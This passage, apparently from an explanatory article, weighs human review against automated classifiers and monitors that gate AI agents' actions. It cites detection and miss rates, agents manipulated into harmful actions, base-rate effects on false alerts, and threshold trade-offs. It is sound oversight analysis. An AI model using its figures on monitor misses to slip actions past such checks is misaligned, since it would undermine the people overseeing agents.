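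The statement's usefulness also depends on the monitor that writes it. In a separate test without people, the monitor raised alerts for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on six. Hossain and colleagues haven't tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong or incomplete statement. If they didn't, reviewers who read only the statement might do worse than those who had to work through the log.

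The volunteers' only task was to judge requests, which made them more like reviewers than most participants in studies of permission prompts are. They were unpaid members of the public, though, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. No trained reviewers have used the display in a published test.

### Leaving routine decisions to a classifier

The most drastic remedy is to stop asking people about ordinary actions. Anthropic did this when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, after its classifier had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers mostly approved. Hossain and colleagues tried something similar by letting their monitor block actions. In 120 attempts to manipulate each of two agents, blocking reduced the number of times harmful actions went ahead from 52 to six for one agent and from 58 to seven for the other. The agents also finished slightly fewer harmless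 tasks, 100 instead of 104 for one and 106 instead of 110 for the other.

An automatic check is fast and doesn't get tired. Hossain's monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds, while people using its display took 33 seconds. An automatic check also leaves people with fewer cases, so they can spend longer on each.

A classifier's success is weak evidence about why people fail, because the classifier removes repetition, rarity and poor design from the routine decisions all at once. In those decisions, the classifier's mistakes now matter instead of people's. Commands it misses run without anyone seeing them, and its false alarms interrupt useful work. Human review might have stopped few of these misses anyway, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that its classifier missed.

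The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how common bad actions are. Hossain's monitor wrongly raised alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions, or 4.2%. Half of the actions in the test were violations, so 95.5% of its alerts were true. If only 1 action in 10,000 were bad, about 0.2% of its alerts would be true. The monitor also needs complete records. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of them and blocked every action the monitor couldn't evaluate, the agents finished only 77% of harmless tasks.

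Difficult cases may leave a classifier with no good threshold. To catch all 83 dangerous actions in Turan's set, the guard had to stop nearly all of the harmless ones too. This is partly because people disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the set three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. A company that automates the decision has to choose one answer, and some of the classifier's "errors" will be cases where a reasonable user would have chosen differently.

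Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases that the monitor can't decide. In their test there were eight of these, and six were violations. Half of all the actions in that test were bad, so a reviewer at work would find violations in a much smaller share of the undecided cases.

Someone still has to find out which bad actions the classifier misses. If 1 action in 10,000 is bad and the classifier stops 89% of the bad ones, about 1 in 91,000 of the actions it allows is bad, so a reviewer who checked allowed actions at random would almost never find one. Testing the classifier on known bad actions would take much less work, but it would measure misses only for the kinds of action someone thought to include.
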